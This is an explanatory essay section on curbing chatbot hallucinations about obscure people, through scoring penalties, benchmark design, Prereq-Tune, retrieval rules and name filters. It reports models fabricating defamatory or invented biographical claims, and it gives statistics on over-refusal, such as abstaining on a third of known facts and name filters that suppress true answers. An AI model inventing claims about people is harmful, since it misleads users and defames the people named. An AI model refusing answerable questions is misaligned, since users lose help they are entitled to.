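If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining scores zero, then an answer with probability c of being correct has an expected score of c − (1 − c). This is above zero only if c is above 50%, so a model that maximises its score should abstain below that. If a wrong answer loses k points instead, the expected score is c − k(1 − c), and the model should answer only when c is above k/(1 + k).

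Without a penalty for wrong answers, a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0. Suppose a training program samples eight replies to a question about an unknown person, and seven name a wrong town while one says "I don't know". All eight get the same score, so training doesn't favour the honest reply. If one of the guesses happened to be right, training would favour guessing. With the penalty, "I don't know" scores highest of the original eight replies, so training makes it more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded correct answers most, abstentions less and wrong answers least, and reports 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

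The next table shows how several penalties affect two guesses about Tarcsafi. It assumes that 30% of engineers with Hungarian names come from Budapest and that 85% of engineers with published biographies hold a doctorate.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Expected score for "Budapest" | Expected score for "doctorate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.70 |
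| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.00 | −0.50 |

Even a penalty of 1 makes the birthplace a bad guess, but the doctorate remains a good one until the penalty is well above 5. The model gets the same score whether it recalled the doctorate or inferred it from how common doctorates are. Training of this kind should therefore remove unlikely guesses first and leave the most typical details. The model would make fewer false statements about people, but the remaining ones would be even more stereotyped.

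It also matters whether a biography's claims are scored separately or as a whole. If each claim is scored separately, a model gains by adding any claim that is more likely to be right than the threshold. If one false claim makes the whole biography count as wrong, the model has to stop earlier. For example, if claims are independent and each is 95% certain, 13 of them are all true 51% of the time, and 14 are all true 49% of the time. At a penalty of 1, where the threshold is 50%, the best biography therefore has at most 13 claims.

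All this assumes that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Zucchet and colleagues' model was overconfident about people who weren't in its training data. Penalizing wrong guesses can correct overconfidence on the kinds of questions used in training, but the correction may not carry over to other kinds.

### Penalties in benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to train models this way as long as popular benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined give credit only for right answers. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication.

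They doubt that more tests of hallucination would help, because the standard tests would outweigh them. They propose adding a penalty to the standard tests and stating it in each question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, with this penalty for a mistake:

points lost = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9, as in the table about Tarcsafi. Some school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have used similar rules. If the question doesn't state the threshold, either abstaining often or abstaining rarely could be defended as the right policy. If it does, a single model can do best at every threshold by abstaining whenever its confidence is below it.

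Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is crude. It penalizes all errors equally, so inventing a murder conviction counts no more than getting a graduation year wrong. They considered penalties that reflect real harm, but found them impractical because harm depends on the use and the user. "I don't know" is also only one way to express doubt, and a person might prefer "probably Hungarian" to either a specific town or a refusal.

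Another objection is that a model might learn to abstain only when the question mentions a penalty. People asking a chatbot about an engineer don't state a threshold, so the developer would have to choose one. Changing the benchmarks may not change that choice if customers prefer an assistant that always answers.

### How often models guess

Results from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) show how much the scoring rule matters. The researchers asked 13 models about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names to make 8,000 fake names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products. Another model judged whether each reply treated the thing as real. In a separate test, the models answered 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia pages that ranged from obscure to prominent. The last two columns of the table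 are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Treated invented things as real | Wikipedia questions refused | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 32% | 12% | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 52% | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 53% | 43% | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 8% | 17% | 75% | −58 |

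On a test that counts only right answers, GPT-4o easily beats Llama 3.1 405B. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Llama scores higher. Counting only right answers could also mislead a developer comparing the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. The newer one gave right answers to about 10% more of the questions, but wrong answers to 22% more, and it was much more likely to describe things that don't exist.

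Bang and colleagues count every refusal to answer a Wikipedia-based question as a mistake, because the models had probably trained on the page. This overstates how often refusing is wrong. A model can fail to learn a fact that was in its training text, and it should then abstain.

GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined names but 19% of the invented businesses, events and products. The two groups cover different subjects, so the comparison isn't exact, but familiar parts probably make a name more convincing. An unknown person's name is usually made of familiar parts too. But the test included no people, and its models date from 2024.

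More recent figures come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose benchmark covers business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones equally and ignores refusals. It also reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + unanswered)

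The denominator leaves out the questions a model got right, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of leaving blank. It doesn't measure how many of the model's answers are wrong. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and leaves 20 blank has a rate of 50%. A model that gets 90 right, gets 5 wrong and leaves 5 blank has the same rate, although it makes a quarter as many false statements.

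In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The next table shows published rates, accuracies and net scores for three leading models, with missing values calculated from the definitions.

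| Model | Right | Wrong | Rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the list, and its implied rate of 69% is higher than Astra's. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right but ranked first because it made so few false statements. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only half a point, Claude Fable 5.1 would rank slightly ahead.

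A low rate also doesn't mean that a model knows much. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in the ranking in September, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon didn't have one of the top three net scores in October, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right.

These results partly support Kalai and colleagues. The benchmark is now one of nine in Artificial Analysis' main ranking of models, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations, so a developer can gain from caution. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the original questions. The questions have since changed, so the comparison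 with Gemini 4 is rough, but a fall from 88% to 4% or 11% is too large to dismiss. Other developers faced the same penalty and still released models that usually guess.

None of these rates measures how models answer questions about an obscure engineer. A model trained to be careful about tax law may decline to answer a tax question but still invent a birthplace for the engineer, because biographies normally include one.

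### Avoiding lessons in invention

Developers can also try to avoid teaching a model to guess. Fine-tuning a model on facts it hasn't already learned teaches it the "blind guess" that Kang and colleagues described.

Liu and colleagues try to prevent this with a method called Prereq-Tune, which teaches the facts before the task. It uses LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a developer can train and attach to a model without changing the original weights:

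1. Train a "knowledge" adapter on statements about the people in the fine-tuning examples.
2. Freeze that adapter, attach a "skill" adapter, and train only the second one to write the biographies.
3. Remove the knowledge adapter and keep the skill adapter.

During the second step, the model already has every fact in the biographies, so it never has to guess. The people can even be fictitious, which lets the researchers control exactly which facts the model has. They trained several knowledge adapters with different facts about the same person. One adapter might contain only Avery Linwood's birth year and another only the birthplace. The correct biography for each adapter mentioned only the fact in that adapter. The skill adapter therefore had to learn to write the facts the model has and omit the rest, which is what one would want it to do for Tarcsafi.

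Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on the 183 people from FActScore. The numbers of true and false claims are approximate because they come from multiplying two averages.

| Fine-tuning | Claims correct | Claims per biography | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 32.7% | 20.8 | 7 | 14 |
| Only well-known real people | 41.2% | 15.4 | 6 | 9 |
| Fictitious people, without the first step | 15.4% | 20.6 | 3 | 17 |
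| Prereq-Tune with fictitious people | 45.3% | 16.0 | 7 | 9 |

Prereq-Tune removed about five false claims per biography without losing true ones. The third row shows that the same fictitious biographies did great damage without the first step. Leaving little-known people out of the training data, as Ghosal and colleagues recommended, achieved much of the reduction with less work.

The researchers also checked that the model relied on the adapters. They made two new ones, one for a version of the fictitious Mira Telka who was an astrophysicist and one for a version who was an architect. On questions about people like Telka, the model's answers matched whichever adapter was attached about 95% of the time. With neither attached, its answers matched one version 15.5% of the time and the other 5.2%, almost the same as a model that had never trained on fictitious people. Some of those matches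 must have been lucky guesses, so the model still guessed when it had no relevant information.

More than half of the claims in the best biographies were still false. When the method also trained the model to abstain, the model declined to answer 86% of short questions about facts it didn't know, but also 34% of those about facts it did know. An ordinary abstention method did almost as well on both measures.

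For models that have to learn new facts during fine-tuning, Dang and colleagues propose the less demanding fix of adding familiar facts at the end. Familiar examples making up only 5% of the training set helped much more at the end than mixed in throughout. At 20%, accuracy came close to that of a model fine-tuned entirely on familiar facts. The fix also helped with attributes that the added examples didn't cover, so it did more than remind the model of particular answers.

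To use this method, a developer has to know which facts the model has already learned. Dang and colleagues knew because they had taught the model the facts themselves, in up to 50 wordings each. Most of their experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with checks on models of up to 32 billion. The method also protects only what a model has already learned, so it can't supply Tarcsafi's birthplace.

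### Teaching more facts

If a fact appears too rarely in the training data for a model to learn it, a developer can repeat it there. Allen-Zhu and Li found, using invented biographies, that rewording a fact each time helps more than copying it. Another language model can write the variations cheaply.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, used plain repetition of training examples to make their models less calibrated, because the lower limit on a base model's error rate is weaker when the model is poorly calibrated. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced hallucinations by up to 40%, with little effect on accuracy. Developers usually remove duplicates from training text, and this result suggests that they could sometimes leave a few in. But the model may simply produce the repeated statements more often, which helps less when a question is about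 a particular person whose facts were not repeated.

Covering everyone would take a lot of training data. If a short biography takes 100 tokens and a small model needs 1,000 exposures to store it reliably, covering 100 million people would take 10 trillion tokens. Meta used roughly 15 trillion to train Llama 3. Larger models need fewer exposures, but each additional person still takes up capacity. Repetition would also reinforce mistakes, such as the wrong employer in the trade directory, and it can't teach a model details that no document records.

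There are arguments for and against training a model to recall these facts at all. The argument for it is that a true answer does less harm than an invented one, and European law requires personal data to be accurate. If people will ask about Tarcsafi anyway, the correct answer, Leeds, is better than the invented one, Budapest. The argument against it is that abstaining also avoids the false answer, without putting a private person's details into a product used by a billion people. Copilot gave Martin Bernklau's correct address and phone number, which was arguably as worrying as its false statements about him. Deleting a single fact from a model's weights is harder and less reliable than having a website delete a page.

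The case for abstention is stronger for private people, because few users need a stranger's birthplace, while many have good reason to ask what a public official has done. Engineers with published patents and papers fall in between, and a model could reasonably learn about their work but not their personal lives. Training methods that separate facts from skills could help enforce this distinction. With Prereq-Tune's knowledge adapter removed, the model answered only 4% of questions about the fictitious people in its training data, about the same as a model never trained on them. A model fine-tuned directly on the same material answered 58%. A developer could therefore teach a model to write biographies from private records without making it memorize them.

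### Supplying documents

Retrieval puts facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on its weights for them. If a source such as a conference programme changes, the next answer can change too, and an operator can remove a page from the document store when someone objects. A reader can also follow a citation and see whether the page supports the claim. However, the system has to search every time, and retrieval makes scattered personal information easier to collect.

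For little-documented people, a search often finds little or nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about incentives also applies to models with search, because a benchmark that rewards guessing still rewards it when the search fails. Renze's memoir shows that the request itself can prompt invention, since most of the retested entries lacked a confirmed scene even when the model had excerpts from Renze's records.

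Retrieval therefore works best with a rule for handling missing details. A system could list only the details that its documents state and leave the rest blank. It could also avoid asking the model for a "full biography", which calls for a birthplace and a degree whether or not the search found them. Such a rule requires no extra training, and Wang and Song's results suggest that current models would often follow it. The rule wouldn't help if the retrieved page contained errors or described someone else with the same name.

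### Blocking names

OpenAI has used a blunter remedy for some of the people its chatbot defamed. By late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write certain names, including Jonathan Turley's and Brian Hood's. This appeared to be an output filter separate from the model.

A filter like this works immediately and needs no retraining, but it suppresses true statements along with false ones. It made ChatGPT useless for questions about Turley's legal writing or Hood's work as a mayor. It also affects everyone else with the same name. Users noticed the filters largely because ChatGPT refused to write "David Mayer", a name many people share, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. The filter also leaves the model's weights unchanged. noyb raised this objection in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case, arguing that false information may remain in the system even if users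 no longer see it.

Blocking a list of names protects only people who have found out what a chatbot says about them and persuaded the company to act. Filtering by type of claim could protect the others. For example, a system could withhold any statement that a named person committed a crime unless a retrieved document says so. That rule would have blocked the story about Holmen's children, which had no source. It might not have helped Bernklau, because Copilot could retrieve his own reporting on the crimes.
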